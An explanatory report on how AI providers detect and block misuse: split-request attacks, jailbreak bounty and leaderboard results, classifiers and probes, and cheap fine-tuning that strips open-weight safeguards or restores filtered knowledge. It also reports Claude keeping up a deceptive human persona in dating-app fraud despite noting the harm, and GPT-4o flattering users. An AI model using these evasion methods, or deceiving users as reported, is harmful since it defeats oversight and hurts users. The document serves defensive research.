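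Fraud is often hard to recognize from the messages alone. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. Users paid to keep the conversations going. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and neither the payments nor the advertising appeared in any exchange. An app that told its customers they were talking to software could have sent many of the same messages.

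App stores can read an advertisement, so they were better placed to notice the fraud, but the studio had designed its apps to hide features from reviewers. In a few conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued to play the part, so more context would not have helped in those cases.

### When every request is innocent

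A man who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and write requests for quotations in three languages. The items he wanted included German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and he planned to buy these through a distributor in China. Anthropic says such requests seem "individually mundane". Together they showed a scheme to get around European trade controls, and he described the scheme openly in briefings to his director. Anthropic could connect the requests because they were all in one account.

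Other users split their work on purpose. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building hacking tools, but its safeguards worked less consistently once he divided the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, say that filters rely on harmful intent showing in single prompts or responses, but harm can come from a sequence of steps that look harmless.

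Researchers had described the problem well before these cases. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one. A year later Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that a person can combine models without either having to break its rules, using a weak one without safeguards to plan the work and a stronger one, with its safeguards intact, for the difficult but innocent-looking parts.

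Later work has concentrated on detection. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found split requests much harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks because they resemble honest questions, and splitting a task more finely made detection harder still. Checks that kept each user's history did consistently better than those that judged each request separately. *TwinGate* (2026) is a defence for services that can't tell which requests come from the same person. It links requests by their apparent purpose, and its developers report that it did substantially better than earlier methods.

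*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a forbidden project. They might belong to three strangers, each with an honest use for one piece, or to one person who will combine the answers on his own computer. The provider's records can be identical in both cases, so a monitor has to treat them the same way, either blocking three honest customers or letting the attacker finish. Analysing the requests more cleverly can't help, because they don't show whether one person controls all three accounts.

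Sun and colleagues prove how well even an ideal monitor could do. If the honest people who need such pieces return through accounts that the provider recognises, the monitor can treat requests from unfamiliar accounts as suspicious and block them while refusing few honest requests. If honest people also arrive through new accounts, an unfamiliar account no longer helps to identify an attacker. Once attackers can try again after each refusal, their chance of success approaches 100 per cent at any low rate of wrongly blocked requests, even against the ideal monitor.

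They measure the cost to honest users as

share of honest requests blocked = s × m + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of honest requests that resemble a piece of a forbidden project. The monitor blocks a share m of those requests and a share b of the other honest requests. The limits are 1 per cent for m and 0.5 per cent for b. If s is 2 per cent, a monitor at both limits blocks 0.51 per cent of honest requests, which is already a lot for a service with millions of users.

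The tests used 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. None of the ten monitors stopped the attacks within those limits, even though one had exact information about which piece each request would supply. On kinds of task new to the monitors, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

The proof assumes, fairly realistically, that an attacker can keep finding accounts that the provider can't connect. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and its operator was back within days. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and of switching to a second pool when it lost the first. But Anthropic eventually connected the accounts in both cases. Real offenders share payment methods, network addresses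 and habits, so they are often easier to trace than the attacker in the proof.

### Accurate answers in the wrong institution

Sometimes a provider can identify the customer and read every request, and still find no output to block. Anthropic describes a user it believes was a contractor for Chinese officials. The user had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into government briefings. Some briefings slanted the wording or recommended action against people, but much of the work was translating and summarising public articles. A newspaper might want the same work done, but here the officials who received the briefings were a danger to any dissident named in them.

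In Mali, one subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to write software for the state intelligence service. The resulting platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and produces a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Models on the agency's own computers write the dossiers, so the dossiers never pass through Anthropic's filters. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped the engineering work but not the platform.

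A filter on Claude could only have judged the code, and code for surveillance often resembles code for ordinary business, such as the code a phone company's fraud department uses to search call records. In a similar case, Claude refused two Iranian security units' explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

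Discrimination can be just as hard to detect in a single output. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and the model rejects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one district but only 100 of 1,000 from another, although the two groups have similar incomes and debts. Each refusal may quote the applicant's file accurately. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the two groups. A program can easily do that, but the bank holds the records, so it must either choose to make the comparison or be ordered to.

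The European Union therefore regulates how AI is used. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) explains that nobody may use AI to rank how likely people are to default on a loan based on unrelated personal data, such as their origin or skin colour. Police may not use facial features alone to predict that somebody will commit a crime. An inspector can enforce these bans by examining what data a system uses and what officials do with the result, even if each score looks reasonable.

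### Asking who instead of why

When developers can't tell what a request is for, they increasingly ask who is making it. The hardest cases are in biology. Anthropic found one researcher using Claude to design molecules from animal venoms, with the stated goal of developing painkillers. The same methods could produce paralysing agents. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons. A stricter filter would also have blocked the painkiller research.

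Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through "trusted user programs". It wants to use information about the account and the institution behind it, and to keep enough data to investigate misuse. It has already launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that restrict a wide range of biological questions. Because of the risk of cyberattacks, it keeps its Mythos models from the general public, though Mozilla got early access.

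Vetting resembles the customer check on a DNA order and has the same weakness, since a real scientist at a real laboratory passes easily and may not even have to lie. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work and would have said so honestly if asked about their purpose.

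A trusted account can also be used by someone other than its holder. Criminals used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Somebody used another account to draft a grant application for research on relatives of smallpox. That account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so vetting the reseller would have revealed little about any of them.

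Access restrictions also affect some people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic closed the venom researcher's account because the researcher was in a country it doesn't serve, and it says it does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. A student in the same country who wanted help with a vaccine would also be excluded. In countries that Anthropic does serve, vetting by institution favours people who belong to one. A security researcher who works alone, or a biologist between jobs, may know as much as a university employee but has nobody to vouch for them.

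Sun and colleagues note that strong identity checks reduce privacy as well as access, so even the users a developer accepts lose some privacy. A drug company may have good reason to demand that nobody stores its questions about an unpublished compound, but the covert service for virologists also used a no-storage arrangement to hide what its customers were asking. When Claude would refuse a request, the service sent it to a competitor's model. Vetting by one developer therefore achieves less if another developer will answer the same question for anybody.

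### Evidence that checks across requests work

Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so they are examples of misuse that its checks can catch. Nobody knows how many offenders Anthropic missed, so the accounts can't be used to calculate what share of misuse the checks catch.

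In a better test, a provider could pay outsiders to complete harmless projects that stand in for forbidden ones, spreading the work over many requests and accounts. Only the outsiders, not the provider's investigators, would know which requests belonged together. The provider should report the share of projects completed, because a monitor can block many requests without stopping any project. It would also help to know how long each project took and how much the accounts cost, since a check that turns an afternoon's work into three months' is worth having even if it never stops anybody.

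Retries greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Sun and colleagues' tasks need about four pieces each on average. If a monitor blocks each request for a piece half the time, at random, an attacker who tries once for each of four pieces gets all of them about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). With up to five tries for each, the figure rises to about 88 per cent ((1 − 0.5⁵)⁴). A test that allows only one try would therefore greatly overstate how well this monitor stops attackers who can retry.

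The test also has to count the honest users whom the monitor blocks, and should count separately those who ask for the same things as the attackers. If their requests make up 2 per cent of honest traffic, a monitor could refuse all of them and still allow 98 per cent of honest traffic. The test should include kinds of project that the monitor's designers have never seen, because otherwise a good result may only show that the monitor recognises familiar ones.

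Comparing the offenders that different providers find could give a rough idea of how much real misuse they miss. Anthropic found a political influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip, which suggests that each company sometimes catches what the other doesn't. Suppose that, among offenders who use both services, one company independently finds 100, the other finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The first company has then found 20 of the second's 80, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all such offenders, there are about 400, and the two companies have missed 240. The true total is probably higher than this estimate, because both companies probably find the careless offenders most easily. They would also have to compare their lists before exchanging tips, because tips would add to the overlap.

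## How well filters hold when the developer keeps the model

An attacker who spreads work over many accounts is hard to catch because each request looks harmless. Other people ask a hosted model outright for something the developer forbids, and reword the request when the model declines. A rewording that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Testers can produce jailbreaks in bulk and score the answers, so there is much better evidence about this kind of misuse than about most others.

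### Where a developer can stop a request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model how to make a nerve agent, in words that would get past the model's training to refuse. A filter on requests may still block the question before the model starts to answer, and a filter on replies can cut the answer off mid-sentence.

The developer can also look inside the model. As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them tend to appear when the conversation is about something dangerous. A probe is a very small program that multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and turns the total into an estimate of how likely the conversation is to be harmful. Because a probe needs access to the activations, only someone who runs the model can use one.

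All of these checks have to evaluate one conversation within seconds. Account review is slower but covers days of requests, and the provider can then close the account, as Anthropic did with the spies it caught in 2025.

More now depends on these safeguards than when developers first built them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two OpenAI models a simulated company network to break into, with the usual safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test, which AISI had spent five months building, in just over five hours without human help.

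### Anthropic's filters and the people who attacked them

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what users may and may not ask about. For example, they may ask about the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model writes large numbers of allowed and forbidden requests and replies, and software translates and rewords them. Anthropic then trains one filter for requests and another for replies on these examples. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and retrain the filters.

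Anthropic tested two versions of its filters. The first was a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also blocked about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical as a commercial product.

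The second version was practical, raising the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test with thousands of attacks, the filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The attacks were computer-generated, so the test did not measure how well the filters hold against people who are free to study them and try again.

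Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, reports on a week-long public challenge in February 2025 to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

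The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to test the recipe. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week and didn't use account review to stop people who repeatedly triggered them. But a government that wanted a weapon could pay far more than the prizes.

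Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak at all, since one that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' reason is that a novice needs help with nearly every step of a long process. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, his chance of getting all ten is

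0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent

They offer this kind of calculation only as an illustration. It also supports Willison, because a trained chemist stuck on just two steps would have a 36 per cent chance (0.6²) of getting through both. Universal jailbreaks are therefore a reasonable measure of the danger from novices but a poor one for experts. Developers may be moving towards a finer scale. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards.

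### The second generation

The first filters judged the request and the reply separately, and later testing found attacks that exploited this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with one filter that judges each reply together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more computation, so they added a lightweight first stage that sends only suspicious conversations to that filter.

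In the final version the first stage is a probe. For one medium-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, against about 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, which combines both opinions:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × filter's score

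The system blocks the conversation if the final score is too high. It blocks fewer than one in 100 of the conversations that reach the second stage.

The table compares the versions. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Share of real traffic blocked |
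|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in the extra computing that filters need is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they add about 1 per cent to the computing for one of its models, down from 23.7 per cent. The same page reports an 87 per cent drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38 per cent a year earlier to 0.05 per cent. But the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested alongside the new one blocked only 0.073 per cent of traffic, and compared with that figure the drop is about a third. Their 0.05 per cent also covers everything the new system would have blocked, including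 any requests that should be blocked, so the share of honest requests blocked is probably a little lower.

The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests, because the last row is based on a single jailbreak. If the newest system failed as often as the first generation, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks, but there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds.

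The results also depended on who did the testing. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version that had no probe, but experts working outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the final version after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

Jailbreaks sometimes make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on a test of advanced science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong might fail for that reason alone. Developers probably can't rely on this effect for long, since more recent research finds that it disappears as models become more capable.

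### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Anthropic tested only its own models and had an interest in the results. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four companies' hosted models in the same way (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers started with 67 jailbreak building blocks, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more.

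Timm and colleagues then wrote 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each combination first had to work on at least half of a small sample of requests in a field, and then on half of a larger sample. Combinations that passed both tests were tried on all 72 requests in that field. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field.

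| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | About $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | About $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 |

Expert-designed combinations were much more effective than random ones where the safeguards were weak. Against Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's, although the expert hadn't tailored them to any model. Neither kind produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Two slightly older models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks, so the result doesn't seem to be limited to one release.

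A newer model may be safer in some fields but not in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the number for Grok 4.5 was about the same or higher.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Software scored the answers, and when people checked 600 of them by hand, they found that the software had missed about 24 per cent of the successes but had counted only about 2 per cent of the failures as successes.

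The zeros need to be read more carefully because Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target by examining each response and changing the next attempt accordingly. They call such attacks particularly effective against the best-defended models, but running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. A determined attacker with only one target wouldn't face that cost.

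Even for attacks that don't adapt, the random test's 1,000 failures can't rule out a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a collection of 100 million would contain 300,000 working jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. The expert's 500 failures make a rate that high less likely but don't exclude it.

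The tests also covered only conversations, not agents with tools, and nobody checked whether the forbidden answers were correct. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for comparing how easy models are to break, but they are a poor estimate of what a criminal would pay.

For these reasons Timm and colleagues treat their test as a minimum standard, which an insecure model may still pass. A model that fails lacks defences that competitors already use and have described publicly, so its developer can hardly claim that nothing better was possible. The researchers believe the two strongest sets of safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and repair.

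### How long an expert needs

AISI's specialists can spend hours on one model, which makes them more like the attackers FAR.AI left out. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time the specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The announcement accompanied the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. Protection varied between companies, and AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

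Several hours of work is a real obstacle to a curious teenager, who may also lack the skill, but a small one to an intelligence service. Automation may also reduce the obstacle. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's July test of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't cover attacks of this kind, so the results don't show whether those models would withstand it.

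The evidence suggests that good filters on a hosted model stop nearly all casual and recycled attempts. They also make a skilled attacker work for hours or days, but nobody has shown that they stop one.

### The cost of stopping 99 requests

A filter that catches almost every malicious request can still block far more honest requests than malicious ones, because honest requests are much more common. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 99 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest. The filter would block 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 honest ones.

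| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | About 50,000 | About 50,100 |
| Answered | 1 | About 9,950,000 | About 9,950,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 500 is malicious, so the provider would be foolish to close an account, let alone call the police, because of a single block. Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.05 per cent, close to what Cunningham and colleagues measured, would reduce the number of wrongful blocks to about 5,000, but about 50 honest requests would still be blocked for every malicious one.

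Whether the filter is worth having depends on the harm at stake. The earlier test for refusing a whole kind of request compared the harm prevented, H, with what an honest user loses, B. A filter refuses only some requests of each kind, so the test becomes

p × c × H > (1 − p) × w × B

Here p is the share of requests that are malicious, c is the share of those the filter catches, and w is the share of honest requests it wrongly blocks. In the example, p is 1 in 100,000, c is 0.99 and w is 0.005, so H has to be more than about 505 times B. If the provider refused every request instead, H would have to be 99,999 times B. A good filter is therefore worth using against much smaller harms than a blanket ban is.

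Suppose each wrongful block wastes ten minutes of somebody's time. The filter is then worth having if the malicious requests it stops would each have done, on average, more harm than the loss of about 84 hours of people's time. As with a blanket refusal, a filter on business letters would fail this test and a filter on pathogens would pass it. Even if only one malicious request in 10,000 would have led to an epidemic that killed 1,000 people, stopping 99 malicious requests would save about ten lives on average, with about 8,300 hours lost to wrongful blocks.

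But some losses could be much larger than the ten-minute average. The emergency doctor whose question about poisons was blocked could have lost a patient. Wrongful blocks also fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles what the filter forbids. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions. If chemists sent 1 per cent of the 10 million requests and received all 50,000 wrongful blocks, the filter would refuse half of their requests. Vetted accounts with a looser filter could spare some chemists these refusals.

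### When another model will answer

The calculation so far assumes that a blocked request does no harm, but someone Claude refuses can ask Grok. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes this point in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Some misusers already switch models this way, such as the covert service for virologists that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

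Suppose the 99 malicious requests came from 99 people, and 80 of them got the same help from another company's model with weaker safeguards. The filter then prevented only 19 people from getting help, but it still blocked 50,000 honest requests. For the filter to be worth using, helping one of those 19 people would have to do about 2,600 times as much harm as blocking one honest request. The filter is as accurate as before, but its benefit has fallen by about four-fifths because the other company chose weaker safeguards.

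A strong filter can be useful even when another model has a weak one, because the weakly filtered model may not be capable enough for the attack. FAR.AI's slogan goes too far if it means otherwise. AISI saw the two OpenAI models do original security research on their own, which it had not seen before. If no other available model can do that, filters on those two restrict a capability that attackers can't get elsewhere. This advantage may not last long, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The delay can still be valuable if potential victims use it to repair their systems.

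Switching to another model also takes some effort, and careless people may give up at the first refusal, though nobody seems to know how many do. A public ranking makes it easier for them to choose another model because it shows which ones have the weakest safeguards, although FAR.AI withheld the details of the successful jailbreaks and warned the companies before publishing. The ranking also embarrasses the companies at the bottom, and that benefit presumably outweighs the help it gives attackers, because determined attackers would have found the weak models anyway.

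Because people refused by one model can switch to another, the next improvement would do most good in the weakest hosted models. Raising the strongest filter from 99 to 99.9 per cent would stop about one more of the 100 malicious requests, and perhaps none if the person who made it then used another model. Bringing the weakest hosted models up to the standard of the others would remove an easy alternative for everyone refused elsewhere. Companies with good filters can't fix their competitors' models, and a company with poor filters may prefer to save the money and keep the customers who dislike refusals. This is a strong reason for a law that sets a minimum standard for all hosted models.

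### Counting attacks that did not happen

All of these tests count blocked attempts. They don't measure how many frauds or poisonings the blocks prevented, because a blocked person may have been bluffing, may have lacked the skill to use the answer, or may have found it somewhere else. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2025 update that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because developers release new models faster than anyone can study the old ones. They add in the 2026 edition that systematic data on the frequency and severity of crimes involving AI-generated content are limited, so there is no good baseline for estimating how many crimes the blocks prevented.

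For common crimes, providers could test whether filters reduce harm. A company introducing a scam filter could switch it on in some countries a few months before others, and banks could compare their customers' losses. The comparison would account for scammers who moved to another model, because the losses they caused would still be counted. It would work only if the company served a large share of the scammers and applied the filter according to where the victims lived, which a provider can't always tell. Even so, a clear fall in losses would be better evidence than even a large number of blocked prompts.

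Nobody could ethically run that experiment with weapons, and waiting for results would take too long. If an attack would happen on average once in 20 years without filters, there is a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) that any five years would pass without one anyway. A few years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the filters had helped.

Researchers could give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills as a forbidden one, and set a model's filters to treat the task as forbidden. One group would use the model without filters, a second would use it with them, and a third would use the filtered model plus any other model on the market. Suppose 40 per cent of the first group finished the task, 15 per cent of the second and 35 per cent of the third. The filters would then have stopped 25 people in every 100 when no other models were available, but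 only 5 when they were. To make the third group realistic, the other models would have to treat the task as forbidden too, which would need their developers' cooperation.

Investigators could also learn from people who went ahead with their plans. A convicted offender's devices may contain his conversations with several models, showing which ones refused him and whether he then found help. But people who gave up after a refusal never reach court, so this evidence leaves out the filter's successes. A provider can count the accounts that become inactive after a block, but it can't tell whether the user abandoned his plan or took it to a competitor unless the competitor agrees to compare records.

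## What remains of a limit once the weights are released

Providers can compare records only because people send requests to the providers' computers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer has no log to examine and no account to close.

He can also leave out any filter the developer publishes with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable.

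A released model keeps its trained refusals, but fine-tuning can remove them cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that in 2023 Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. In 2024 Deeb and Roger, and separately Łucki and colleagues, showed that a little fine-tuning could bring back knowledge that developers had tried to make trained models unlearn. Removing safeguards seems to have stayed easy, since Gomes reports that in 2025 AISI estimated it took a few dozen examples and a few minutes.

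Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to modify one themselves, because others share their modified models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

The developer can't take a release back either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can publish a corrected version, but the correction works only where people choose to install it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026), and a misuser has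 no reason to install it.

Limits outside the model, such as a bank's payment cap or a DNA company's checks, remain in place after the weights are released. It is still an open question whether any limits inside the model can too.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

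Theft of a model's weights can be worse than their release. The developer may have kept the model from the public because of what it can do, and may not know it was stolen. A developer that relied on filters to block access to dangerous knowledge may also have left that knowledge in the model. But a spy agency that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, so fewer people may end up with a copy.

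The jailbreak results for hosted models therefore hold only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. Gomes suggests hardware that protects the weights while the model is running. This could help a company that keeps its weights private, but not one that has published them. People can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers, as Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing. Whoever trains the new model decides what it refuses.

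### A model that never learned the subject

Fine-tuning removes refusals so easily partly because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, and only the tendency to refuse has to change. Researchers have therefore tried to keep that knowledge out of models from the start.

The best-known attempt is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked with a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, a published set of biology questions on subjects close to biological weapons, and filtered the training text in up to two stages:

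1. A language model drew up a list of telling terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Software then searched every training document for the terms and kept any document with fewer than two. About 92 per cent passed.
2. A small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labelled, read the documents that the list had caught and decided which to remove.

The second stage matters because a word such as "pathogen" also appears in a lot of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues used this stage only in the milder of their two versions, and only for the last part of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from about 9 per cent to 5 per cent. Everywhere else they removed every document that matched the list. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

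They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model received the unfiltered text for comparison. When the test made the models judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered text scored about as well as random guessing. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the ignorance would last by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, each step being one round of adjustments to the weights. Earlier defences, which developers applied to finished models, had failed within several hundred steps at most.

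The filtered models also withstood ordinary fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on encyclopaedia articles, the models' knowledge of the forbidden subjects didn't change. Training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a subject. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could remove that kind of limit by accident.

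Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in a passage it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. They note that somebody who can find the right passage could read it without the model. This is more reassuring about experts than about novices who need the passage explained.

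The researchers also tried to do more than keep a model ignorant, by training it on false biology. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the model's scores on the forbidden subjects. They suspect that even false biology taught the model enough vocabulary to guess well.

Filtering suits only some kinds of misuse. It works poorly on narrow behaviours and, according to Casper and colleagues, also seems to fail for very narrow scientific topics. Nobody yet knows how well it would work against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It seems hopeless against fraud, since the documents that teach a model to write business letters also teach it to write phishing emails.

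### The price of putting it back

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences, but it costs very little money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports what it costs to undo this kind of filtering. The team, which included AISI staff, studied models that learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viruses out of the training data as a precaution.

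Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on all the proteins in a public database and others on the same data without viral proteins. They compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the mutations and 0 is no better than chance. From the smallest size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the gains were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231. The filter therefore limited improvement on viral proteins with almost no effect on improvement elsewhere, as its designers intended, and it worked better in larger models.

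Then they retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took, and its price, for the basic test of predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations, and the prices are based on a rate of $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

| Weights in the model | Computing needed to restore the ability | Approximate price |
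|---|---|---|
| 8 million or 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Even the largest model needed no more than about 1.4 billion tokens of retraining, less than half a per cent of the 315 billion used in its original training. The retraining slightly worsened the model's predictions about other proteins, but by far less than it improved those about viruses.

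Maiwald and colleagues made the same calculation for the *Deep Ignorance* model. One full retraining run took close to ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues had expected something like this, writing that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" because somebody who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) adds that measured resistance can depend on how a model's weights happen to be represented, as well as on what the model has learned.

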